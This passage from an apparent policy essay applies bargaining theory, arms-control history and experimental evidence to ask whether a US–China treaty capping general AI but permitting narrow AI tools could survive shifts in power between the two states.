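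None of this requires a country to lose power relative to another. The countries in the RAND model are identical, and complying never weakens one relative to the other. A prisoner's dilemma is also a commitment problem in the broad sense, since neither side can bind itself to hold back, but freezing the balance of power would not solve it. Patience also has opposite effects in the two cases, since it helps to deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma but makes a slow decline in power harder to accept.

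In a tool-only treaty, the temptation to cheat concerns the banned general AI, since states can improve permitted tools without cheating. The RAND model probably describes the lagging state's problem if that state complains mainly about secret training runs, but it doesn't apply if the complaint is about factory software that the leader develops openly and lawfully.

### Inspections that reveal too little or too much

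Fear of secret cheating seems an obvious reason for rivals to reject arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reply that a state can usually dispel this fear by letting its rival look. In their model one state may arm secretly, and the other rewards it for not doing so. The deal deters cheating when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance of catching one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the deal can offer, G is how much better success is than being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The cheat loses its reward if inspectors catch it or if it succeeds, because success makes the new weapons obvious.

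Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. Inspectors then need roughly a one-in-three chance of catching the programme each round. If success were worth 100 instead of 50, they would need an 88 per cent chance.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a violator would arm and its rival would respond as quickly as they would have without a treaty. Neither side would lose militarily by signing, and both would save the cost of arming.

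An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, and the inspecting government can't credibly promise not to use that knowledge. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible. This is also a commitment problem, but it comes from the inspections and could arise between states whose relative power was otherwise constant.

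The clearest sign that a state fears how inspectors' findings will be used is that it refuses them access even while complying. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a belief that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

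### AI in the "dead zone"

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 technologies to see which create the worst conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets. They look at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

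Between the world wars, states could limit warships without inspections because guns and armour distinguish them from cargo vessels, even though both are part of a huge maritime industry. Civilian and military nuclear plants can look alike, but they are fairly isolated from other activities, so a government can admit inspectors without exposing its conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose civilian and military uses look alike and are also widespread. Almost every attempt to control such technologies has failed.

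Anti-satellite weapons show why. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans struggled to prove that it wasn't one. Inspections might have settled the question, but in 1984 the Reagan administration judged that they would reveal too much about military and civilian space systems.

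In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, because checking an AI model could require access to algorithms, training data and plans for using it. They instead propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by giving it distinct hardware.

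The argument applies to some parts of a tool-only treaty more than others. To enforce a cap on training, inspectors only have to tell a large run from a small one, which is easier than determining its purpose. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and chips might be able to prove how they were used without revealing the details. Checking the methods used in medium-sized runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, would expose more information. Any limit on the permitted tools themselves would fall in the dead zone, because software that coordinates warehouse robots may closely resemble software that coordinates drones. Inspectors might therefore be able to verify the ban on general AI but not the extra limits on tools that would keep the balance of power from shifting.

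Monitoring also requires both sides to have some interest in it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) thinks an agreement to declare large training runs in advance is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. A side that expects a lasting and decisive lead has little reason to give its rival notice. If it refuses inspections on grounds of secrecy, that concern may be real or an excuse.

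One way to tell whether verification or shifting power is blocking a treaty is to offer a narrower one. If verification is the main obstacle, governments may still agree to limit whatever they can monitor without inspections. In early 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. If shifting power is the obstacle, a narrower treaty may make the lagging state less willing to sign, because it leaves more of the leading state's growth in power unrestricted.

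### When the leader chooses its own rise

The breakdown condition takes the expected shift in power as given. But a state often grows stronger because its government decides to build something, and its rival may be able to deter that decision. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analysed this case in 2014. As Coe and Vaynman explain their result, the state can arm in this case, or the rival go to war to prevent it, only if the rival can't be sure whether the state is arming.

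To see why, suppose two equal states each expect half of the benefits, fighting would lower each state's payoff by 0.05 a year, and δ is 0.95. The leader is considering a sensor network that would cut the lagging state's share to 0.30 next year. That is below the threshold of about 0.37, so the lagging state would rather fight than let the leader finish. If the lagging state can see construction begin and stop it by fighting, the leader would end up with 0.45 a year instead of 0.50, so it doesn't build and there is no war. A smaller network that cut the share only to 0.42 might be worth building, but it wouldn't cause a war either, because the two states could still agree on new terms.

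If the lagging state can't see what is in the leader's facilities, the leader might build a network in secret, and the lagging state might attack one that doesn't exist. On the same test, the agreement fails once the lagging state puts the chance of a hidden network above about 65 per cent. The commitment problem is still necessary for the agreement to fail, because the lagging state would have no reason to fight a leader that could bind itself never to exploit the network. But uncertainty is now necessary too. Coe and Vaynman add that inspections could remove the uncertainty, unless the inspecting side might exploit what they reveal.

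States partly choose how much their AI tools grow. A state has to fund and order a submarine-tracking network, a large missile defence or a military targeting system, and much of the hardware is visible. Debs and Monteiro's result gives some hope that good monitoring and a credible threat would prevent both such projects and conflict over them. The hope is weaker for software that the leading state can deploy within weeks, because the lagging state may not see the decision until it has taken effect.

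The slow industrial gains in the earlier worked estimate, by contrast, would come from thousands of companies adopting better design and factory software, so a rival would have no single decision to deter. The leader's government could in principle tax or restrict that growth, but only by giving up much of what the treaty was meant to preserve. Fearon and Powell's models, which take the shift in power as given, therefore fit this part of the problem better, and perfect information wouldn't solve it.

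Unlike a strike, leaving the treaty would not remove the sensor network, so a threat to leave deters the leader only if losing the treaty would hurt the leader more than the new tool would help. A treaty can therefore end with one side openly leaving, even when both sides foresaw every step.

### Would a wider American lead make China more willing?

McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden administration, expects a growing American lead to make an agreement easier to reach. On this view, Beijing won't accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating. If Beijing saw a "wide and rapidly expanding" gap and regarded American AI as a grave threat, it would welcome even modest limits on the United States. It would also comply, because superior American models could help detect and punish violations. McGuire therefore recommends tightening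 export controls first and seeking a substantial agreement later.

McGuire cites the 2024 talks on AI safety between the United States and China as evidence of Chinese reluctance. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Chinese military strategists have also argued that Soviet concessions on arms control contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. But people who believe this might resist a deal even more if China were falling behind.

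McGuire's phrase "wide and rapidly expanding" combines the size of a gap with its growth, which have different effects. Suppose conflict costs each side 0.05, and the lagging state could expect a share of 0.15 this year and every year after. It would accept anything above 0.10, and the leader would concede up to 0.20. The deal would be very unequal, but both sides would have reason to keep it. If the lagging state instead starts at 0.40 and expects to fall to 0.15 within a year, the sum in the breakdown condition is 0.35 + 0.95 × 0.80, or 1.11, and no division can hold. The lagging state ends up equally weak in both cases, so the
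 expected decline is what prevents a deal in the second.

McGuire could be right if China were already far behind and expected to stay there. The danger would come while American policy was lengthening America's lead from eight months towards 24. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that rivals may take extreme preventive action if American AI looks threatening enough, and McGuire hopes this same perception of threat will bring China to negotiate.

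Whether a rapidly growing lead encourages a lagging state to sign also depends on what the treaty would stop. The lagging state compares how it would fare with and without the treaty. If it would average a share of 0.20 in an open race, a treaty that permanently preserved a share of 0.35 would be attractive, and faster American progress would make it more so. But if permitted tools and continuing chip controls would reduce its share to 0.20 anyway, signing would only delay the loss. Pressure from a growing lead is therefore a better argument for a treaty that limits the sources of that lead than for one that caps only general AI.

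McGuire's account of compliance is also one-sided. Better American models might detect Chinese violations, but they wouldn't stop the United States from demanding new terms once it was stronger. They might also make inspections more dangerous for China, because an inspector with better analytical tools can infer more from the same visit.

Other writers disagree with McGuire about how the size of the gap, apart from its growth, affects the chances of a deal. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a military technology race is, since cooperation could help both powers get transformative AI at about the same time. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. In the bargaining model, the size of a stable gap doesn't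 by itself prevent a deal, but the model leaves out national pride and the hope of an unexpected breakthrough, either of which might lead a government to refuse an otherwise acceptable deal.

Goldstein and Salib nevertheless think the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* gives reasons to doubt that trade restrictions, one form of pressure, work well on China. When Washington restricted trade, Beijing put export controls on rare earth minerals, of which it controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply. Supply chains also rerouted around tariffs.

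A treaty could also fail before any of these problems arose. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that enforcement matters only if rivals are open to a deal in principle, and that each side's wish for the best terms can get in the way of cooperation that would benefit both. If American officials expect their lead to grow and Chinese officials expect to catch up, both have reason to wait. Washington would see this as Chinese bad faith and Beijing would see it as American bullying, but their underlying disagreement would be about who is gaining.

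### Evidence that would decide between the two views

A lagging state's willingness to talk doesn't show which view is right, because it would like to limit a fast-growing rival on either one. A Chinese request for American chips doesn't show this either, because China might want the chips in order to catch up, as McGuire suspects, or as compensation for accepting a weaker position.

Observers could learn more from the guarantees that China sought. If pressure works as McGuire expects and China is falling behind, it should accept limits on both countries' general AI without insisting on much protection against later American growth. If the commitment problem is the main obstacle, China should demand limits on permitted tools, large benefits at the start or an easy way to leave the treaty, and it should keep demanding them even after inspections convince it that the United States is complying.

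The best comparison would hold the size of the lead constant and vary whether it is growing. Suppose that China trailed by 18 months in two periods, once while the gap was widening and once after it had been steady for several years. If McGuire's argument is right, China would cooperate in both periods, and perhaps more in the first. If the commitment argument is right, China would prepare more for exit in the first, such as by stockpiling chips or keeping general-AI teams together. Chinese officials' estimates of the gap would matter more than American benchmarks, because the behavior of a government that thinks it is catching up doesn't show how it would act in decline.

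The record from 2026 is too thin to rule out other explanations. The September agreement on a dialogue came while many reports still described the gap as closing, and the November pledge on military decisions came as reports began to describe it as widening. The pledge is still vague, and China accepted no known limit on its AI development in either month. The pledge is therefore only weak evidence against McGuire's doubt that either country would give up the advantages of military AI outside nuclear weapons. A stronger test would be an offer that constrained both countries' general AI but left American chip controls in place. If China accepted it while its own experts expected the gap to keep widening, that would be good evidence for McGuire.

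## What past treaties, statistics and experiments show

No government has yet been bound by a cap on AI, so evidence about how such a treaty might fail has to come from older agreements, statistics on war and laboratory games. A shift in power is easy to find around the time an older agreement collapsed. It counts as a cause only if the side that left or attacked expected its relative power to decline if it waited, and probably would not have acted otherwise.

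### Japan and the naval treaties

In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in Washington to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. The United States also promised not to add fortifications to most of its bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan's smaller fleet much more useful near home. In London in 1930 the three countries extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of the American total in heavy cruisers. The treaty allowed it 60 per cent, but the Americans agreed to finish their last few cruisers slowly enough that the actual figure would stay near 70 until the next conference.

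These treaties allowed power to shift without anyone breaking the rules. The United States had left much of its quota unbuilt, while Japan had built nearly all of its own. When Congress authorised construction up to the limits in March 1934, Japan faced a relative decline. In December it gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving.

Japan's exit from the naval treaties is probably the closest historical parallel to a lagging state leaving a tool-only treaty because of its rival's lawful growth. The American naval programme seems to have strengthened Japan's case for leaving, but it wasn't necessary to it. Japanese officers had campaigned against the ratios for years, partly because they resented formal inferiority, and by 1934 they had forced many of the treaties' senior supporters out of the navy. Japan's main demand was a common ceiling for the largest fleets, and it would probably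 have demanded this even if Congress had done nothing.

Leaving then made Japan's position much worse, because it freed a rival with an economy several times larger. In July 1940, after Germany had defeated France, Congress authorised a 70 per cent expansion of the US Navy. Historians often quote a Japanese projection that Japan's fleet would fall from about 70 per cent of America's in late 1941 to 30 per cent in 1944. The table converts these ratios into Japan's share in the breakdown condition twice, once assuming that fighting strength is proportional to tonnage and once assuming, as many naval theorists of the time believed, that it rises with the square of tonnage.

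| Year | Japan's fleet relative to America's | Japan's share, proportional | Japan's share, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 1942 | 65% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 1943 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1944 | 30% | 0.23 | 0.08 |

With δ at 0.95 and war losses of 0.05 for each side, the three-year sum is 0.98 in the proportional version, so a bargain was barely possible. In the squared version the sum is 1.02 and the bargain fails, although it holds over one or two years. It would also hold over three years if war losses were above about 0.06. Japan lost far more than that in the war, but its leaders were hoping for a short war and a negotiated peace. If the United States could have dictated new terms every year, the bargain would fail in both versions at almost any level of war losses. It would fail in 1942, just after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and just before the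 steepest part of the fall.

Shifting power was not the only cause of Japan's decision to attack the United States. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports to Japan, which bought most of its oil from America. The Japanese navy's oil reserves would have lasted about two years at most. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, use the Second World War to illustrate a different commitment problem, in which a dominant state can't credibly promise not to exploit its control over resources that a weaker state needs.

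In their model, the weaker state invests first and the dominant state then takes part of the proceeds. The weaker state can keep only a share that matches its chance of winning a war, so it invests too little. Suppose investing I produces 20√I. A state that kept everything would invest 100 and produce 200, for a net gain of 100. A state that could keep only 30 per cent would invest 9 and produce 60, for a combined net gain of 51 for the two countries, so 49 is lost under peace. In the two-period version, with δ at 0.95, war becomes unavoidable if the two sides' combined costs of fighting are below about 24 a period. If the weaker state could keep half, the loss under peace would be only 25 and the threshold would fall to about 12.

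This argument does not require a change in relative power. Monteiro and Debs conclude that even a weak state that expects to rise may fight, and they count Japan as a rising state. That classification is reasonable over several decades but hard to reconcile with the naval projection for 1941 to 1944. Levy suggests that Pearl Harbor may have been partly a preventive attack, with Japan trying to secure its regional superiority before it lost the chance, and that American coercion may also have had a preventive motive.

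Without the shipbuilding, the embargo would still have left Japan running out of oil, and Japan would probably still have tried to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. It might have waited if it had faced the shipbuilding but no embargo. So the projected shift in naval power helps explain why Japan's leaders felt they had to act in 1941 and not two years later, but it probably didn't cause the war alone.

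Chip controls resemble the embargo, and lawful improvement in AI tools resembles the shipbuilding. A treaty could keep the balance of tools steady and still fail if the leader could cut off the lagging state's computing at will. Monteiro and Debs think that trade institutions reduce this kind of danger by giving a dominant state more to lose if it singles out one weaker country.

### The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

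In the Iran nuclear deal, the side that stood to lose power over time was the stronger one. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The limits lengthened the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. But the main limits on centrifuges were due to ease after about ten years, and those on the enriched stockpile after fifteen. President Barack Obama, who defended the deal, acknowledged that the time needed might then shrink almost to zero. Israel and the United States could thus foresee from the deal's schedule when it would become much harder for them to stop an Iranian bomb.

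Donald Trump gave the expiry dates of the limits in the Iran nuclear deal as one of his reasons for withdrawing in May 2018. But the timing doesn't fit a preventive motive very well. A state worried about the limits expiring should normally stay while they hold and leave shortly before they lapse. In 2018 international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and the most important limits had years to run. The US withdrawal gave Iran a reason to abandon the limits early. Iran began exceeding them a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

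A better argument for the preventive explanation is that the deal let Iran keep developing ballistic missiles, and sanctions relief gave it money to spend on allied militias. Critics who believed that Iran was gaining strength in these areas every year had a reason to leave the deal long before the nuclear limits expired. The tools permitted under an AI treaty pose a similar problem.

Even so, Britain, France and Germany faced the same expiry dates and stayed in the Iran nuclear deal. They had less to fear from Iran than Israel did, but the United States had also been willing to stay in it under Obama. Trump had campaigned against the deal and wanted a broader one. A change of leader and a gamble on better terms explain the American exit more easily than any change in Iran's power.

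The attacks of June 2025 fit the theory better. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. By then Iran had a large stock of highly enriched uranium, which made waiting look dangerous. Attacking also looked less risky than usual, because Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iranian air defences. Israel called its attack pre-emptive, but Iran had no nuclear weapon to use, so in the terms used here it was preventive. Israel and the United States attacked again in early 2026, and a much wider war followed. Their aims by then went well beyond the nuclear programme, so the second war is weaker evidence about prevention.

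In both Japan's case and Iran's, much of the shift in power that preceded the attack came after the treaty broke down, and partly because it did. An analyst who looked only at the trend under the treaty would have underestimated the danger. Assessing a tool-only treaty therefore requires estimating what each side could do in the years after exit, when general AI would be legal again.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) judged an attack less likely than media coverage implied. They thought that states rarely attack each other's nuclear facilities unless they have fought before, and Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Iran had also scattered its facilities and might have hidden some. The forecast held for 13 years, until the 2025 strikes. About a year before those strikes, the condition that Fuhrmann and Kreps had emphasised changed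 when Iran and Israel fired directly on each other's territory.

### Arms control between the United States and Russia

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. It stayed in the treaty while trying to bring Russia back into compliance, then withdrew in 2019.

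The official reason for the US withdrawal was Russian cheating. But China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned ranges, which American commanders complained they couldn't match. Washington would have found it much harder to justify leaving if Russia had complied, especially to its European allies, and it might have pressed Russia for longer if China had had no such missiles. In 2024 the US Army sent a launcher for missiles of the once-banned type to the Philippines, so China clearly mattered to how the United States wanted to use its new freedom. Both causes seem to have contributed, and it is hard to say whether either alone would have been enough.

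The breakdown condition compares only the two members, so it would not have accounted for China's role. A treaty between the United States and China could pass the test comfortably and still fail because a third country, not bound by the cap, was catching up with one of them.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 it offered to observe them for another year. The two governments did not agree on a formal replacement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, when its only permitted extension ran out.

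This is poor evidence for a commitment problem between the members. The ceilings were equal, and neither side expected the treaty to leave it far behind the other. The war in Ukraine explains the suspension. Many American officials didn't want the same limits again, partly because China's arsenal was growing. By American estimates, it grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. The United States wanted China included in a new agreement, but China refused, citing its smaller arsenal.

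China's arsenal roughly tripled in four years, and the United States responded with plans and budgets but did not attack. That supports Fearon's view that nuclear weapons make preventive war between great powers unlikely. But the limits still expired. Leaving an agreement is easiest on its expiry date, because a government can drop it then without breaking it or even announcing that it is leaving.

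### How often an expected shift leads to conflict

Cases that people remember because they ended badly can't show how often expected shifts in power cause trouble. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) cites a count by Graham Allison that has the same problem. Allison found war in 12 of 16 historical cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. That rate depends heavily on which rivalries he counted as challenges, and most of the 16 predate nuclear weapons.

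The theory of commitment problems is about the shifts in power that leaders expect, but most statistical studies measure the power that states already have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's future chance of winning a war against a particular opponent. They found that when this expected chance rose, the opponent became more likely to start a war against that state.

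This study is the most direct statistical support for the mechanism, but it has limits as a guide to AI treaties. A researcher's forecast can differ from what a government believed at the time, and no forecast built on past wars can include the effects of new AI tools. Wars are also so rare that even a large proportional increase in the risk may leave it small in any given year. The study is about starting wars, so it can't be used to estimate how often states would leave a treaty peacefully.

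Nuclear programmes offer a closer parallel, because observers can see that a particular technology is about to change the balance of power. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, such programmes between 1941 and 2000. Serious consideration included asking another country to help with an attack and cabinet-level officials privately advocating one.

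Past violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor. Its coefficient was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers reproduced the figure from the original data and code in 2020. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 0.9 to 4.8. Programmes in highly autocratic states also attracted more attention from potential attackers. These results suggest that a government fears the same expected shift in power much more when it comes from an old enemy with an unpredictable regime, though neither factor measures such a shift.

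Findings differ on whether the likely consequences of attacking a nuclear program deter states. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough, and reject the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds them back. But Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several cases in which such fears did hold states back. India feared condemnation if it bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. George W. Bush expected "severe blowback" from bombing Syria's reactor in 2007 and declined, after which Israel bombed it. The United States left Chinese and North Korean sites alone partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. These findings may be compatible if expected consequences matter a good deal in particular decisions but vary too little, or are too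 hard to measure, to show up across a whole dataset.

### Windows that states let pass

Richard Ned Lebow examined in 1984 whether states attack when they have a temporary military advantage, and concluded that they usually don't. In 1905, for example, Germany didn't attack France, even though France's main ally, Russia, could have given it little help because it had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany went to war nine years later, when conditions were much worse for it.

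Levy objects that Lebow mostly studied moments when the balance of power favoured a state, and paid less attention to cases where a state expected the balance to get worse. A government with a lasting advantage can hold back without losing anything, so we can infer little from its restraint about what it would do if the advantage were about to disappear. Lebow's finding is therefore better evidence against the idea that strong states attack because they can than against the idea that states attack to prevent their own decline.

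The nuclear record partly answers this objection, since rivals have only a limited time to attack a weapons programme before it produces a bomb. Fuhrmann describes many governments that considered an attack and held back. John F. Kennedy's administration discussed using sabotage by Taiwanese agents, and even tactical nuclear weapons, to stop China from building a bomb. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969 and asked for American help against South Africa's in the 1970s. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute.

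Fuhrmann's chapter describes eight pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other's programme in peacetime or a crisis and didn't, leaving out calls for war against the Soviet Union in the 1950s, plans for retaliation, and Iran. In two other pairs, Israel did attack, striking Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, which makes two attacks in ten pairs. Adding the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 makes it four in twelve. This rate should not carry much weight, because the events of a single month raise it from a fifth to a third, and counting secret deliberations that never became public would lower it. Still, it suggests that serious discussion of an attack is a much weaker warning than it sounds.

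An article in Military Strategy Magazine notes that most declining states took the less drastic step of counter-balancing against a rising rival, for example by buying more weapons and conscripting more soldiers. A lagging state under an AI treaty could likewise spend more on its own tools, harden its nuclear forces or look for allies. Each of these would slow the fall in p′, so assuming that the lagging state does nothing will exaggerate the danger.

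Deterrence may also prevent some opportunities for preventive attack from arising. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that Debs and Monteiro's argument about visible arms programmes implies that a state will often not start a programme that would provoke an attack. Records of attacks then contain mostly ambiguous programmes, such as Iran's, which its government always described as peaceful. Permitted AI tools are similarly ambiguous, so the low rate of attack on openly declared weapons programmes may not apply to them.

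The nuclear record suggests that strikes would be unlikely under a treaty between the United States and China. Israel's two peacetime targets before 2025 each had one crucial site and no nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States have many data centres and can retaliate. The record provides much less evidence about whether either country would leave the treaty.

### What happens in the laboratory

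Experiments let a researcher change one condition and hold everything else fixed, which is impossible with historical evidence. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's model with two groups of 36 students in 2009. One student proposed how to divide a prize worth $1. The other could accept the offer or force a lottery for the whole prize, which cost each of them 20 cents. The proposer had a 30 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first period and 70 per cent in later periods. After each period, the computer decided at random whether the pair would continue.

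The chance of continuing was 70 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in the other. This chance serves as δ in Fearon's original condition. Responders should always reject the first offer when δ is 0.7, but a deal is possible when it is 0.3.

Once the students had some experience, responders rejected 63 per cent of first offers when the interaction was likely to continue and 51 per cent when it wasn't, a difference that is only suggestive (p = 0.08). Among offers of at least half the prize, the gap was wider (61 per cent against 45 per cent) and less likely to be due to chance. A longer future made conflict somewhat more common, as the theory predicts, whereas many prisoner's dilemma experiments find the opposite.

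Half the responders fought even when a deal was available, partly because proposers offered too little. Proposers needed to give up 73 per cent of the first prize, but they offered an average of 56 per cent at first and 63 per cent later. A leader able to compensate its rival might also offer too little, because the right amount looks absurdly generous.

Abbink and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 470 students in Nanjing. Each game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made the offers. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30 per cent chance in the second. The winner of a fight took all 20 tokens, and fighting cost each player 5. Fighting at once was therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player, while the rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason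 to give anything in the second. The table shows how often declining players fought in the first stage when the researchers changed one condition at a time.

| Change from the basic game | Theory predicts | Rate of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fight | 56.6% |
| Declining player's chance starts at 70 per cent | Peace | 41.0% |
| Second-stage offer is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players chat for two minutes first | Fight | 28.9% |
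| Same partner for all 20 rounds | Fight | 37.4% |
| A fight costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% |
| A fight costs 1 token each | Fight | 71.8% |

The first change reduced the rate by about 16 points, whereas in theory it should have cut it from 100 per cent to zero. This is a good reason to treat the breakdown condition as something that raises or lowers a risk. A treaty with a sum of 0.98 is not much safer than one with a sum of 1.02.

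Binding promises reduced conflict less than they could have, mainly because rising players often offered too little. They needed to offer at least 11 tokens over the two stages but offered less in 42 per cent of games. Declining players fought in 60 per cent of those games and in 32 per cent of the others. Being able to make binding promises also didn't increase rising players' average earnings, though it did increase those of declining players. A leading state might therefore see little benefit in binding itself, even if doing so made conflict less likely.

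Letting players chat roughly halved the rate of fighting, a larger effect than theory allows, although announcements of what a player planned to offer in the second stage had no measurable effect. In the games with chat, players often settled on an equal split in both stages, and declining players rejected a first-stage offer of 5 tokens 31 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent in the basic game. These results are encouraging about dialogue, but students who have just talked to each other and are playing for small sums may trust each other more than two defence ministries would.

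The cost of fighting made the largest difference to how often declining players fought, although it hardly matters in Fearon's model. In the Nanjing game the declining player already expected nothing in the second stage, so a higher cost couldn't worsen the later terms and only made fighting less attractive. When a fight cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 in the first stage, only 8 per cent of declining players fought.

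The direction of the effects is more useful than the rates in the table, because the players were students and their choices can't show how often governments would go to war. A state loses much less by leaving a treaty than by going to war, so the closer comparison for exit is the game in which a fight cost 1 token. In that game the rising player's generosity made no clear difference, and 65 per cent of declining players fought even when the rising player offered them everything available in the first stage.

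## Writing treaty terms that slow or offset the shift

A treaty can survive some change in the balance of power. In the earlier ten-year example, the treaty failed when the lagging state lost 5 points a year. Terms that cut the yearly loss to 3 points would save it. However, if the leader could dictate new terms every year, a loss of 3 points would still be slightly too large.

Drafters can slow the shift by limiting whatever makes the leader stronger, or offset it by compensating the lagging state. *Demonstrating Restraint* leaves open whether preserving a balance of AI capabilities would work better than promises about how the leader will use its AI. Limits on capability change what the leader will be able to do, so the lagging state needs less trust in the leader's intentions.

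### When states can trade away future power

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength. In the basic model, two states bargain over two periods, and each offer divides both territory and military resources. The military resources determine who would win a war in the next period. When the states can trade both, every equilibrium is peaceful, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise be, because the rising state gives up enough strength now that it couldn't demand much later.

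Governments have sometimes slowed or offset a shift in power. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the rebuilt French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which could monitor them and fine violators. West Germany could still grow its economy but could no longer rearm without giving early warning.

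The peaceful result assumes that military resources are useful only in war. A state that gives up cannons loses strength but nothing it would enjoy in peacetime. Factory software and chip-design tools are also useful in peacetime, which creates a problem specific to tool-only treaties. States would accept a ban on general AI partly because they could keep the drugs, materials and productive factories that narrow tools make possible. Capping those tools would slow the shift in power but also give up the benefits that helped make the treaty acceptable. Chadefaux similarly doubts that China would reduce its economic growth simply to reassure its neighbours.

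The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much benefit a treaty can lose before it fails. When the lagging state loses 3 points a year, the sum in the breakdown condition peaks at about 0.914, which leaves a margin of 8.6 per cent of the yearly benefits. If the caps that slowed the loss to 3 points also reduced the two states' benefits by more than 8.6 per cent, and leaving the treaty would restore those benefits, the treaty would still fail. Drafters therefore have good reason to start with caps on tools that matter a great deal in war and little elsewhere.

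When the same resource provides both benefits and power, the deal can also fail because the rising side is less patient than the declining one. Suppose the declining side has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now, and war costs each side 5 per cent of one period's benefits. The rising side is growing so fast that if the declining side holds a share x of the resource now, the declining side's chance of winning next period is only x³. If both sides value the two periods equally, they can agree that the declining side holds 80 per cent now, which gives it a 51 per cent chance later. But a rising side that ignored the second period would concede at most 75 per cent. That would leave the declining side with a 42 per cent chance later, so it would rather fight now.

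Chadefaux suggests that autocracies may be more patient than democracies, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. The United States and China would be such a pair if American tools kept pulling ahead. But nobody can observe a government's patience directly, and Chadefaux treats the idea as speculative.

### Caps on military uses

A treaty could ban permitted tools from particular military jobs, such as choosing targets or tracking submarines, but still allow civilian uses. This would give up relatively few of the benefits, but inspectors would struggle to check compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a chip would have difficulty determining whether it was controlling a drone, much less whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

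Counting equipment is easier. States could agree to keep their armed forces at roughly their current size, for example by not building huge drone fleets, and inspectors could check much of this without special chips. The main weaknesses are that a government might convert civilian drones quickly and that better hacking or military planning may need no new equipment.

Military caps also do not affect industrial production, the slowest part of the shift, which caused most of the lasting loss in the earlier worked estimate. A ban on submarine-tracking networks, for example, is still worth having because it covers the tools most likely to cause panic.

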